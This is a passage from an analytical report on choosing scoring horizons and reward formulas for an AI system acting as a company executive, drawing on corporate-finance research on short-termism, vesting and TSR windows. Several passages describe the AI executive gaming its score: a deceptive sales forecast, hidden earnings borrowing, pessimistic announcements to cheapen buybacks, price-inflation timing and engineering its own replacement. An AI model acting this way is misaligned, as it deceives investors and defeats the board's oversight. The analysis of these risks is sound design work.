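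Under the theorem, any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, even a share price inflated by a speculative bubble, for the same reason that the $10m deception earned nothing. A good potential only makes learning faster. According to Klassen's slides, the ideal potential is the true value of each situation under the best policy. An agent scored with that potential could ignore everything beyond the current quarter and still choose correctly, because a bad decision would immediately produce a negative score.

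The theorem holds only under conditions that a company could easily break. The potential must depend only on the current situation, which here must include investors' beliefs. The formula must use the same γ that the agent applies to its own rewards. Falls in the potential must count in full. The run must either continue indefinitely with γ below 1 or end in a state whose potential is zero.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the last condition fails. An agent can finish in one of two places. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent should choose the reward of 100, but for any γ above about 0.1 the shaped reward leads it to choose the reward of 0. Grześ derives the same sum as above, in which the final potential remains, and recommends setting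 that potential to zero.

For a company, this remedy would be worse than the problem. If the company's final market value counted as zero, the executive would score highest by selling everything and paying out the cash before the last day. Grześ assumes that nothing after the end matters, but owners care a great deal about what happens to the company afterward. They need to keep the final price in the score and accept that it may be wrong.

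Developers can also choose how much the agent relies on interim prices. A common method, generalised advantage estimation, gives a decision credit for its own TD error and those of later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step. The agent relies entirely on the next price when λ is 0, and on everything up to the final price when λ is 1. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) interprets λ as an additional discount factor applied after reward shaping. This extra discount is risky in our setting because it could make the agent tolerant of inflated prices even if the developer leaves γ unchanged. With γ at 0.981 and λ at 0.9, a correction eight quarters later counts at 37% of its size, compared with 86% under the owners' own discount.

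### If investors count only part of the later cash

So far the problems have come from the agent's horizon. Now suppose that the agent cares only about the first score and that investors are short-sighted, counting a project's first year of cash in full but only a fraction f of all later cash. The table shows the present value they would put on each project at the start.

| Fraction f | Project A | Project B | What the executive does |
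| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | −$3.4m | +$4.5m | Rejects A, accepts B |
| 0.7 | −$1.5m | +$1.4m | Rejects A, accepts B |
| 0.5 | −$0.2m | −$0.6m | Rejects both |
| 0.4 | +$0.4m | −$1.6m | Accepts A, rejects B |

The executive wrongly refuses Project B when f is below about 0.56 and wrongly accepts Project A when f is below about 0.47. So investors can overlook more than 40% of the distant cash before either decision goes wrong. But both projects have wide margins, and the executive would wrongly refuse a project that only just beats the cost of capital if f were even slightly below 1.

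A longer horizon also fixes this problem. At f = 0.4, Project B's first score is −$1.6m, but as the new pump brings in more cash than investors expected, later scores add $6.1m in present value. By quarter 40 the total is $4.5m, the project's true worth. An agent trained over the full ten years with the owners' discount rate would accept Project B even if investors never expected it to pay off.

### Inflated earnings that fool nobody

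Short-termism can occur without systematic investor mistakes like the one in that example, which an economist might say are rare. In Stein's (1989) model, from *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, investors are fully rational, but managers who care about today's share price still damage the company.

In the model, a company's natural earnings consist of a permanent part, which drifts slowly, and a temporary part, which is noise. Investors see only the total. The manager can secretly borrow an amount b from next year's earnings to raise this year's, for instance by cutting customer service. This lowers next year's earnings by c(b). Each further dollar borrowed costs more than the last, because the manager sacrifices the least profitable investments first. The first dollar costs 1 + r, where r is the annual cost of capital, so shareholders do best if the manager borrows nothing.

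The manager holds shares and will sell a fraction π of them at today's price. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the weight that investors put on the latest earnings when they forecast future ones. One more borrowed dollar then has three effects:

- It adds a dollar to this year's dividend.
- It raises the share price by α/r, because investors raise their forecast for every future year by α.
- It takes c′(b) from next year's earnings, and the manager bears this cost only on the shares still held.

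The manager keeps borrowing until the gains and the cost balance, which happens when

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r].

With r at 8%, π at 0.1 and α at 0.2, the right-hand side is 1.5. The manager therefore gives up any hidden investment that returns less than 50% a year, although shareholders would want every investment that returns more than 8%. A manager who never sells (π = 0) uses the correct threshold of 8%.

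Investors know this, so they subtract the amount they expect managers to have added to reported earnings, and the price is right on average. A manager still can't stop inflating earnings, because investors would subtract the usual amount from an honest report too and conclude that the business had got worse. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody would be better off with honest earnings but no manager gains by being the first to report them.

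The result holds only if investors can't see the borrowing. They can see a new factory, so the pump maker's plant is fairly safe. Companies usually report research spending separately, which gives Project B some protection. But customer support is grouped with general operating costs, where investors can't see it separately, and Stein's own example of a hidden investment is extra spending on client coverage. His model therefore gives stronger grounds for expecting the mistake on Project A than on Project B.

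The pressure is weaker when α is small, as it is for a young biotechnology company whose current earnings reveal little about its future. With α at 0.02, the required return in the example falls from 50% to 23%. Stein uses this to answer the objection that the stock market pays high prices for start-ups that lose money. Such companies may not face the pressure that mature ones do. Share prices also tend to rise when companies announce new investments, but Stein argues that this doesn't show that companies invest enough. Prices would also rise if short-sighted managers accepted only exceptional projects, because each announcement would then be especially good news.

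Stein offers one suggestive case. Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker, set up a subsidiary in 1980 to finance young technology companies, and by the end of 1984 it had put over $28m into more than a dozen of them. Analog's earnings excluded their losses until 1985, when a change in accounting standards forced the company to include them. Over the next three years, these losses averaged 18% of profits. New investment through the subsidiary fell from $9.7m in 1984 to $4.5m in 1986, then rose to $6.1m in 1987, while Analog's in-house research spending kept growing. The timing fits the model, but Analog may also have cut investment because the ventures were disappointing for other reasons.

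The same quarterly score can put an AI executive near either extreme of π in Stein's model, depending on how many periods it adds up. If it adds up quarterly excess returns over a long run, using the owners' discount rate, the intermediate prices cancel by the summing identity, and it behaves almost as if π were 0. If each episode is a single period, π is effectively 1, so the executive bears none of next year's cost and will borrow as much as the company can sustain.

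### Shareholders who prefer a short horizon

Owners don't always want to maximize a company's long-run value. *Executive Compensation and Short-Termist Behaviour in Speculative Markets* (Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006) models a stock market in which investors disagree about companies' prospects. In this market, the share price includes the value of being able to sell later to someone too optimistic.

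Suppose two groups of investors both think a share is worth $50. Both also know that next year one group will value it at $55 and the other at $45, but they don't know which. Whoever owns the share next year can keep it if their own group values it at $55, or sell it to the other group if not. The share will be worth $55 to them either way, so, ignoring discounting, investors will pay $55 today, which is $5 above their current valuation only because they expect to disagree.

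Bolton and colleagues show that in such a market, current shareholders can benefit most from paying managers for short-term share performance, even though this reduces long-run value. The pay contract then works as its writers intended. A developer who faithfully trains an AI executive on the wishes of today's shareholders could therefore build the same short-term preference into it.

*Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets* tests the theory using Regulation SHO, a US rule that lifted some restrictions on short selling (selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall in their price). Disagreement inflates prices most when pessimists can't easily sell short, so the theory predicts less short-term pay once the restrictions are lifted. The study finds that companies did give their chief executives less short-term pay after the change. This supports the idea that boards adjust pay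 horizons to the market, but it doesn't measure how much long-run value companies lost under the earlier contracts.

*The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis* (Hellwig 2026) shows that mispriced shares can distort investment even without biased managers or this kind of disagreement. In Hellwig's model, one group of shareholders invests in a company and then sells it to another group, which collects the profits. Share prices overreact to news. The first owners invest too much because they may be able to sell at an inflated price, and they shut down sound companies when share prices fall too low. The losses can become arbitrarily large even in nearly efficient markets, if companies' decisions respond strongly enough to share prices. An AI executive trained intensively on quarterly return might respond more strongly than any human does, though nobody has measured this.

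### Evidence from human executives

Surveys give some support to the worry. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites Poterba and Summers (1995), who found that companies demand higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital would justify. It also cites Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) as evidence that companies pass up profitable investments to meet earnings targets. Stein reports an older survey, taken from Abegglen and Stalk (1985), of about 500 large American and Japanese companies. American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives, and Japanese executives ranked it last. These answers show executives' priorities, but not whether the rejected investments would have paid off.

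Studies of vesting come closer to a test because they look at what managers do when they are about to be able to sell their stock. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, compared companies by how much of the chief executive's stock was due to vest soon. Boards had generally fixed the vesting dates years earlier, so current investment opportunities are unlikely to explain them. Companies with more stock about to vest, and so a higher π in Stein's terms, increased their investment less.

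Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied a change in US accounting rules that led hundreds of companies to let executives' options vest early. The companies did this to avoid reporting an expense, which had little to do with their investment plans. They too cut investment afterwards. Neither study can fully rule out that the managers cut projects that deserved to be cut, but together they are the best evidence here that the date an executive can cash in affects real decisions.

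Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist's *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015) compared publicly listed American companies with similar private ones. The listed companies invested less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. Stein's model predicts this pattern, since α is larger in those industries. But companies choose whether to list, and matching them on size and industry can't remove every difference between the two groups.

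Some scholars doubt that stock markets are short-termist. Steven Kaplan, in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), notes that critics have made the charge for decades. If it were true, he argues, neglected investment should by now have reduced corporate profits, yet profits have held up well. Mark Roe, in *Missing the Target* (2022), observes that investors pay very high prices for technology companies whose profits lie far in the future, and that weak investment has other plausible causes. Others have long argued that pressure from shareholders is useful. Stein attributes to Michael Jensen the view that it stops managers from spending money on projects they like but owners shouldn't want. This would be useful for an AI executive that had learned to over-invest by copying human managers.

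These doubts count strongly against the claim that markets ignore the distant future, which is what a low f would mean, but less against the vesting studies. A market can value long-term projects correctly on average while a manager whose shares vest next month still cuts investments that investors can't see. The manager's incentive matters more for choosing a scoring period, because a board designing an AI executive can set when the system's interest in the company ends but can't control how investors value distant cash flows.

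### How often companies report

Governments have mostly addressed this problem through reporting rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026). Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam studied that period in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018) and found that companies cut investment substantially when they began to report more often.

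The UK dropped its quarterly reporting requirement in 2014. According to the Los Angeles Times, studies have found no major differences in financial performance among the companies that switched to half-yearly reports. This doesn't strictly conflict with the earlier finding, which concerns investment rather than performance. Many British companies also kept reporting quarterly because their investors wanted it, and making quarterly reports optional may do little if investors' habits stay the same.

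The US may now try something similar. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones. According to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), a company would choose once a year and couldn't switch until the next year. Stock exchanges have their own rules, and Nasdaq's currently require quarterly figures.

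Supporters of less frequent reporting have long argued that quarterly reports encourage short-term thinking. Cadwalader's *Revisiting Public Disclosure Frequency* (2025) describes a petition from the Long-Term Stock Exchange, which blamed mandatory quarterly reporting for volatility and underinvestment in innovation. In The Daily Upside's *SEC Is Revamping Earnings Season. Will Companies Really Ditch Quarterly Reports?*, opponents of the change argue that small investors would get information later than institutions that can buy other data. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* predicts that most large and medium-sized companies will keep reporting quarterly, partly because lenders often require it.

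The proposal had not become a rule by late November 2026. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), dated 23 November, still describes it as proposed and expects final rules from the SEC's wider programme in early 2027.

A board could keep scoring its AI executive every quarter under either system, because the share price is available every day. But with half-yearly reports, the price at the end of the first and third quarters would reflect less information about the company, so those two scores would capture less news about the executive's decisions, and some of that news would affect the score a quarter late. The executive could also hide borrowed earnings for longer, provided it repaid them before the next report.

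### What an AI executive inherits

An AI executive has no personal expenses and no shares to sell, so it lacks the need for cash that raises π for human managers. It also doesn't have to impress a future employer. But it may still be impatient. A system trained with the owners' discount factor has no reason to be more impatient than they are, but one trained with a lower γ will be. Language models discount future payments even when nobody has given them a discount rate, as the experiments with delayed payments showed.

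Investors would still misprice the shares, and an AI executive would still have the opportunity to manipulate the price. It might be unusually good at this, because it would know more about the company than any investor and would probably draft the forecasts and announcements they rely on. Unlike the shareholders in Stein's model, however, the owners can record every decision the system makes. If the log showed a cut to customer support in the week before the quarter ended, the board would see that the system was borrowing from later quarters. Outside investors would see this only if the company published the log, and then competitors would read it too.

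The risk of dismissal also remains a problem, even for a system with no feelings about it. Stein treats the chance of a takeover as one possible meaning of π, since a takeover would force the manager to sell at the current price. Dismissal has the same effect on an AI executive if its reward stops when the board removes it. A 10% chance of removal each quarter reduces the weight on later returns by at least another 10% for each quarter of delay, so a γ of 0.981 falls to about 0.88. The system would then gain from the $10m deception much as an agent trained at 0.9 does. In simulation, a developer can avoid this by letting the company continue under a successor and counting the company's later returns in the removed system's score.

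## Scoring by return over several years

A longer scoring period lets investors see more of a project's results before the score is final, so the score depends less on their forecasts. The table assumes the short-sighted investors from the earlier example, who count the coming year's cash in full but only 40% of anything later. It shows how much each of the pump maker's projects adds to a single score whose period begins with the project, in present value at 8% a year.

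| Length of the score | Project A | Project B | What the executive does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year | −$0.6m | −$1.6m | Rejects both |
| Three years | −$2.5m | −$0.5m | Rejects both |
| Five years | −$3.4m | +$1.4m | Rejects A, accepts B |
| Ten years | −$3.4m | +$4.5m | Rejects A, accepts B |

One year is long enough to show the effects of cutting customer support (Project A). The research (Project B) needs about four years, because the new pump only goes on sale at the start of year four. Pay plans for human executives most often use three years, so extending that to five would change this company's decision on Project B.

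### Three-year awards and ten-year locks

A common long-term award for the chief executive of a large listed company is a promise of shares, with the number depending on relative TSR over three years. Relative TSR compares the company's return with those of a group of peers, usually as a rank. An award might pay nothing to a company in the bottom quarter of the group, the target number of shares at the median, and twice the target at the 75th percentile. Appalaraju, Bichimer and Fernley (2019), in *CEO Compensation and Behavioral Insights*, an MBA project for the non-profit FCLTGlobal, argue that three years is too short to motivate long-term behaviour, although many companies call it "long-term".

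Some large investors favor horizons of five years or more. According to Corporate Board Member, the US Council of Institutional Investors defines the long term as at least five years. For some companies, it recommends shares that begin to vest after five years and finish vesting after ten, even if the executive has left by then. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, has also asked for shares locked for five to ten years.

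*Paying for Long-Term Performance* (Bebchuk and Fried, 2009) makes the fullest argument for such locks. Bebchuk and Fried point out that vesting usually keeps the executive at the company, because someone who leaves early loses the shares, and also sets the first date on which the executive can sell. An executive who has worked another year has earned that year's shares and should own them, but the company can still block their sale for a fixed time, such as ten years after vesting. Without a block, executives tend to sell soon after vesting, so they care about the near-term price, and the company has to keep granting new shares to restore their incentive.

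Some companies make executives hold shares until retirement instead. Bebchuk and Fried think this is a mistake, because an executive who believes the shares are overpriced can resign to cash in. The temptation is strongest for the most successful executives, who have the most locked shares. An executive who plans to leave next year will also care mainly about next year's price. If each grant unlocks on a fixed date, leaving early doesn't let the executive sell sooner. Each year's grant unlocks in a different year, so the total payout never depends on the share price on a single date. The executive must not be able to hedge by making a bet that pays off if the shares fall, since that would cancel the incentive. The published version of Bebchuk and Fried's article, from 2010, also proposes limiting how much of their total holding executives can sell.

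This kind of lock makes the executive's pay depend partly on what successors do. Bebchuk and Fried reply that all share-based pay depends on things the executive doesn't control, and that an executive with no stake in the price ten years from now has too little reason to care about it.

An AI executive doesn't need a reason to stay, so only the second purpose of vesting matters for it. The developer could compute the system's score on a set date, whether or not the system is still in charge, much as an executive's shares unlock on a fixed date. Alternatively, the developer could compute the score when it replaces the system, which is like requiring an executive to hold shares until retirement. In that case, a system that could influence when it is replaced might have a reason to bring about its replacement while the share price was high.

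### Do longer incentives change results?

Companies that pay for the long term differ from others in many ways, and a profitable company can more easily be patient. To account for such differences, *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) looked at 808 shareholder proposals from 1997 to 2012 that asked American companies to use more long-term executive pay, such as shares that executives can't sell for some years. It compared companies where the proposal narrowly passed with those where it narrowly failed. A company where 50.1% of votes favoured the proposal should be much like one where 49.9% did, so chance more or less decided which companies came under pressure to lengthen their incentives. On the measures that Flammer and Bansal checked, the two groups did look alike before the vote.

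On the day of the vote, companies where the proposal narrowly passed had a market-adjusted return 1.14 percentage points higher than those where it narrowly failed. For the median company in the sample, worth $14.2bn, that is about $160m. The estimate uses all 808 votes to fit a curve on each side of the threshold. A simple comparison of passed and failed proposals gives a difference of 1.4 points for the 65 that came within 5% of the vote threshold and 2.3 points for the 19 that came within 2.5%, though the last figure is very uncertain with so few votes.

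In the second to fourth years after the vote, return on assets was 0.9 percentage points higher, profit margin 1.9 points higher and annual sales growth 3.9 points higher. All three were slightly lower in the year of the vote, although these falls could easily be due to chance. Spending on research rose by about 0.4% of total assets. The companies also filed more patents, including more that other inventors cited very often and more that were hardly cited at all, as one would expect if executives were taking more risks with research.

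These results show early costs and later gains, as one would expect from a correction of short-termism. But the later gains in profit are only just distinguishable from chance. The one-day return reflects investors' judgement, and their ability to judge the distant future is part of the dispute. The votes also weren't binding, though long-term pay rose substantially after proposals passed. Flammer and Bansal warn that the results may not apply elsewhere, because the companies in their sample were over seven times larger than other public companies and had activist shareholders. They also think companies need some short-term incentives. For a board choosing between three, five and ten years, the main limitation is that the study compares more long-term pay with less and doesn't compare horizons of different lengths.

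*The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation* (Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues, 2012) defines "pay duration" as the average time until each part of an executive's pay vests, weighted by its value, with salary and bonus counting as zero. An executive who gets $400,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares that vest after four years has a pay duration of 2.4 years. In the paper's data on large American companies from 2006 to 2009, the average was 1.44 years for chief executives and 1.22 for all the executives covered. Most share grants took three to five years to vest fully, but the average was lower because many vested in instalments and pay included cash. In Olin Business School's *Establishing an Executive Pay Duration Measure*, Gopalan says that typical projects at these companies last five to ten years.

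Abnormal accruals are accounting entries that move profit between years beyond what is normal for the company's industry. Companies whose chief executives had shorter pay durations used more of the accruals that raise current profit. The link was stronger in small and young companies, where misleading investors is probably easier. Chief executives with shorter pay durations were also more likely to adjust accounts or operations to avoid reporting a loss.

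This evidence is weaker than the evidence from close votes, because boards choose pay duration for reasons that may also affect the accounts. Riskier companies, for example, may have both shorter pay durations and more unusual accounts. Gopalan and colleagues control for risk and use the pay of other chief executives in the same city as a source of variation unrelated to the company's accounts, and they still find that longer pay durations go with lower abnormal accruals. But this finding depends on the adjustments. In the raw data, companies with longer pay durations had higher abnormal accruals.

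Even if short-term pay has this effect, companies may keep using it because it suits some projects. The published version, *Duration of Executive Compensation* (2014), reports longer-term pay in companies with more growth opportunities, long-term assets and research, so boards do seem to match pay to projects to some extent. Executives also dislike risk, and *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* notes that they are likely to want extra pay for waiting longer. In the theoretical model in Gopalan and colleagues' 2012 paper, an executive whose pay is all long-term chooses long projects but makes them too safe, so the best contract mixes long-term and short-term pay.

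An AI executive needn't have this problem, since a system that maximises the expected dollar score is risk-neutral. The logarithmic reward makes the system somewhat risk-averse, because it penalises a 20% loss more than it rewards a 20% gain. But a developer can choose how much risk aversion to build in, so one of the main reasons for basing human executives' pay on short periods doesn't apply to an AI.

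### How little three years of returns reveal

The more serious difficulty with multi-year scores is noise. Suppose an AI executive really does earn shareholders 3% a year more than they require, which would be an excellent result. Suppose also that the share's annual return varies around its average with a standard deviation of 30%, a plausible figure for a single company. The usual test of whether a record is more than luck is the t-statistic, the average excess return divided by its typical random error. Over T years this is

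t = (3% / 30%) × √T = 0.1 × √T.

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2. Three years give 0.17 and ten years give 0.32. Reaching 2 takes 400 years.

With a t-statistic of 0.17, this excellent executive has about a 43% chance of a negative excess return over three years. A bad executive that loses shareholders 3% a year at a similar but unrelated company will have a better three-year record than the excellent one about 40% of the time.

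Splitting the three years into twelve quarters, or 750 trading days, gives a better estimate of how much the return varies, but not of its average. How precise the estimate of the average is depends only on the total time covered. With the logarithmic measure, the average over a given period depends only on the first and last prices. A multi-year score therefore contains more evidence than a quarterly one only because it covers more time.

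Noise in the score mainly hurts anyone trying to learn from it. A board deciding whether to keep its AI executive after three years learns almost nothing from TSR alone. A developer who trained the system on real returns would have the same problem, because the training would mostly reinforce whatever lucky companies happened to do. Noise doesn't change which policy has the highest expected score, so an executive that understands its objective should make the same decisions whether or not the score is noisy.

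In simulation, the developer can run thousands of company-years and average out the luck. But if the simulated customers are more forgiving than real ones, every run will contain the same error, and more runs won't reveal it.

### What comparison with peers removes

Much of the noise comes from outside the company. Bebchuk and Fried attribute only 30% of a company's stock-price movement to factors specific to the company, and the rest to the market and the industry. If that 30% is a share of variance, subtracting the return of similar companies could cut the standard deviation from 30% to about 16% (30% × √0.3), and the time needed to reach a t-statistic of 2 from 400 years to 120.

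That figure is the best case, because the peers' own luck also affects the comparison. With 20 similar peers it rises to 126 years, and with five to 144. Also, only part of the 30% reflects the current executive. Bebchuk and Fried note that the rest includes the work of other employees and earlier chief executives. At the pump maker, returns in year three might depend heavily on a product that someone else approved six years ago.

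Peer comparison also assumes that the company's shares react to industry news about as strongly as its peers' shares do. The executive can make them react more strongly by borrowing. Suppose shares in the industry return an average of 5% a year more than safe assets, and the executive takes on enough debt that the company's shares move one and a half times as much as its peers'. The company will then beat its peers by an expected 2.5% a year, nearly as much as our excellent executive earns through skill, but its shareholders will bear the extra risk. The board can correct for this by estimating how strongly the shares react to the industry and scaling the benchmark to match.

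Another problem is that an executive can improve its relative score by harming rivals. If a price war takes 2% off the pump maker's value and 5% off its competitors', the pump maker's relative return rises by about three points, but a pension fund that owns shares in all of them loses on every holding.

### One model in many companies

A human chief executive runs one company at a time, so nobody can collect 120 years of evidence about one person. Developers can install copies of the same AI system in 40 companies and have 120 company-years of evidence after three years. This could make AI executives much easier to evaluate than human ones, depending on how independent the 40 results are.

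If the returns of any two of the companies have a correlation of ρ, then the average over N companies has a variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N],

where σ² is the variance for one company. The second part shrinks as companies are added, but the first part doesn't. The table shows how long the developer must wait for a t-statistic of 2 after subtracting peer returns, using the best-case 120 years for a single company.

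| Correlation between companies | Years needed with 40 companies | Years needed with any number of companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | No lower limit |
| 0.02 | 5.3 | At least 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 14.7 | At least 12 |
| 0.3 | 38 | At least 36 |

Without peer comparison, this would take much longer. If all the companies are in one industry and 70% of their variance is common, it would take about 280 years even with thousands of companies.

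Subtracting peer returns removes shocks that hit everyone, such as a recession, but not shocks that hit only companies run by this model. Copies of a model read the same news in the same way, so they may all underestimate the same risk or favour the same supplier. If 40 companies make the same bet on copper prices and copper rises, the developer will see 40 good results that all come from one lucky guess. Nobody has yet measured how correlated the results of AI-run companies are, and the table shows that even a small correlation matters a lot. A developer can reduce it by choosing companies in different industries and countries, but the copies will still share the model's habits.

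If the model becomes popular, its skill will also raise the benchmark. If it runs half of the companies in the peer group, for example, a 3% advantage over other executives appears as only 1.5% over the peers, and the best-case 120 years becomes 480. The benchmark should therefore leave out companies run by the same model, which may be hard if companies don't disclose that they use it.

Developers also revise their models often, so a three-year record may cover several versions, or one that is no longer in use. Such a record would still provide some evidence about the developer's methods, but less about the system that the board is about to install.

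### Fixed and rolling windows

A board that wants five-year scores can use fixed windows, with one score for years 1 to 5 and another for years 6 to 10, or rolling windows, where a new five-year period begins every year. The two methods create quite different incentives.

With fixed windows, everything that happens inside a window counts equally, because the executive receives a single score at the end. If the executive issues the sales forecast that inflated the company's value by $10m and was exposed eight quarters later, and does so early in the window, the gain and the loss fall in the same score. They cancel, apart from the charge for the cost of capital, so even an executive that discounts the future too steeply gains nothing.

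In the last two years of a window, the deception's gain counts in the current score and its loss in the next, five years later. An executive with a quarterly γ of 0.9 counts a loss 20 quarters away at only 12% of its size, compared with 43% for a loss eight quarters away. Fixed windows therefore make the deception less attractive in the first three years of each window and more attractive in the last two. They also discourage starting projects partway through a window. With investors who count only 40% of distant cash, the executive would accept Project B at the start of a five-year window, but reject it two years in if it cared only about the current score.

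Rolling windows have no such cliff. With the logarithmic reward, a five-year score is the sum of five one-year scores, so each year's return appears in five different scores. Over a long run, the sum of an executive's five-year scores is five times the sum of its annual scores, so its target is effectively the same. Rolling windows therefore don't make an impatient executive more patient. Each return reaches the executive with the same pattern of delays, so a correction two years after a deception is still discounted by two years, as it would be with annual scores. Rolling windows do give the board a steadier figure.

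Overlapping windows also give too little weight to the final years. If scoring stops after year 10, the return in year 6 counts in five scores and the return in year 10 in only one, so an executive can raise its total score by inflating the price in year 6 and letting it collapse in year 10. The remedy is to finish every window that is open when the executive leaves, including the years under its successor. This is much like Bebchuk and Fried's fixed unlocking dates.

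Contracts for human executives have a similar weakness. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism* (Marinovic and Varas, 2019) derives the best contract for a manager who can manipulate the performance measure at the company's expense. That contract defers pay, but the manager still manipulates more in the final years in office.

### Start prices, end prices and thresholds

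A score that uses the closing price on one day gives the executive a reason to inflate that day's price. Bebchuk and Fried recommend paying executives according to the average price over a long enough period. If good publicity lifts a $50 share to $60 for a single day, a score based on that day gains 20%, while one based on a 60-day average gains only 0.3%. Averaging is easy and works well against brief distortions, but it does little about the inflated forecast, which stayed in the price for two years.

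The starting price matters as much as the final one, and the executive benefits if it is low. Bebchuk and Fried cite studies which found that companies tend to publish bad news and hold back good news shortly before granting executives share options. An option lets its holder buy shares later at a set price, usually the price on the day of the grant. Some boards also changed the timing of the grant. In 2004 the board of Cyberonics, a medical device maker, approved options hours after receiving good news from its regulator. The share price rose the next day, giving the chief executive a paper profit of $2.3m.

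They recommend fixing grant dates in advance and not using the grant-date price to set the terms. The board can easily fix the dates for an AI executive, but every return needs a starting price. If each window begins where the last one ended, lowering the price at that point raises the new score and lowers the old one by about the same amount, so there's little to gain from doing it. The first window has no earlier score to offset the gain, but using the average price over the months before the system takes charge as its starting price would deal with that.

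Peer groups need similar care. An executive that helps to choose its peers will prefer weak ones. Even with a fixed list, the board has to decide in advance how to treat a rival that goes bankrupt or becomes a takeover target. Dropping bankrupt rivals removes the worst returns from the comparison, which makes an average executive look bad.

An all-or-nothing threshold may be the most damaging choice. Suppose the executive earns its full reward if it at least matches its peers over the window and nothing otherwise, and with a year to go it is 10 percentage points behind. If it carries on cautiously, with an expected relative return of zero and a standard deviation of 5%, it has about a 2% chance of catching up. If it makes a large bet that loses 3% on average but has a standard deviation of 30%, its chance is about 33%. It will take the bet, although shareholders would be better off if it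 didn't.

An executive that is 10 points ahead is instead too cautious. Playing safe gives it about a 98% chance of the reward. A project that gains 3% on average with a standard deviation of 30% would lower that chance to 67%, so the executive turns it down even though many shareholders would want it.

Human executives seem to respond to thresholds too. Appalaraju and colleagues cite Bennett (2017), which found that executives whose pay depends on a single goal tend to take actions that push reported performance to the goal or just past it, which may do long-term harm. They also cite a recommendation by Gopalan, Horn and Milbourn that payouts should rise at a constant rate. For an AI executive, this means using the relative return itself as the reward, with no cap, floor or ranking. But the decision to keep or replace the system is always all-or-nothing, so if the system expects to be replaced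 for finishing below the median, it faces that threshold whatever its reward formula. A board could soften this by basing replacement on several kinds of evidence, including how much risk the system took.

### Which shareholders' return?

*The Uneasy Case for Favoring Long-Term Shareholders* (Fried, 2015) disputes the assumption made so far that a longer score, if it works as intended, makes shareholders as a whole better off. Jesse Fried, who also argued for longer locks on executives' shares, shows that long-term shareholders can benefit when managers destroy value, because a company constantly buys shares from some investors and sells them to others.

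Suppose the pump maker has 10 million shares and is really worth $100m, including $30m in cash. Each share is therefore worth $10, but investors are too pessimistic and the shares trade at $6. The executive can invest the cash in a project worth $36m or use it to buy back shares at $6.

| | Invest in the project | Buy back shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company's true value afterwards | $106m | $70m |
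| Shares left | 10 million | 5 million |
| True value per share | $10.60 | $14.00 |
| Return from $6 once the price is right | 77% | 133% |
| Total value, including cash paid out | $106m | $100m |

Compared with the investment, the buyback destroys $6m of value, but the shareholders who stay gain $17m while those who sell at $6 lose $23m. An executive scored on long-run TSR will choose the buyback, because TSR measures the return on a share held to the end of the period. Its score will also be higher if the share price is lower while the company is buying. At $5 the company could buy 6 million shares, and each remaining share would be worth $17.50. An AI executive that writes the company's announcements could therefore raise its score by sounding pessimistic.

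The same problem can arise when a company sells overpriced shares. If investors will pay $15 for a share worth $10, the executive can sell them 5 million new shares for $75m and spend the money on a business worth only $60m. That wastes $15m, but each of the original shareholders' shares ends up worth $10.67. Fried's analysis covers both cases, and he suggests in his abstract that managers who serve long-term shareholders may destroy even more value than those who serve short-term shareholders.

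How much this matters depends on how mispriced the shares are and how well the executive can tell. In the buyback example, long-term holders gain from giving up the project only if the price is below about $8.83, and most companies can pay for both a good project and a buyback. In an earlier abstract, Fried concludes that the case for shifting power to long-term shareholders is substantially weaker than it might appear, but he doesn't claim that short-term scoring is better. Many investors hold shares for years and trade some of them along the way, so they would be on both sides of these deals.

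A board designing an AI executive can also respond by changing the measure. The dollar score described earlier takes the value of the whole company, adds cash paid to shareholders, including through buybacks, and subtracts money raised from new shareholders. The investment scores $106m and the buyback $100m, so the executive invests. It also refuses the overpriced share issue, which scores $85m against $100m for doing nothing. Pay contracts use TSR because it's simple and shareholders can compare it across companies, but a reward function doesn't have to be simple. Like TSR, the dollar score has to run until the share price is right, because a short window would still reflect the investors' pessimism.

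A long horizon can also protect bad decisions. Some legal scholars describe a long-term bias, in which executives favour projects with distant payoffs too much, for instance because they are overconfident about their own plans. Pressure for early results can help by forcing them to show that a project is working. AI executives might share this bias, given the evidence that machines trained on managers' decisions learned to over-invest. An AI executive scored only on ten-year return could keep a failing research project going for years before the failure showed in its score.

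CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Corporate Law's Emphasis on the Long Term Might Mean* (2016) distinguishes a long time horizon from a long life for the company. Shareholders want wealth they can eventually spend, and the post argues that we shouldn't pretend they want the company to last for its own sake. If the pump business is in permanent decline, the best ten-year plan may be to stop investing and return the cash. An executive scored on total value would see this, but one told to "build for the long term" could easily miss it.

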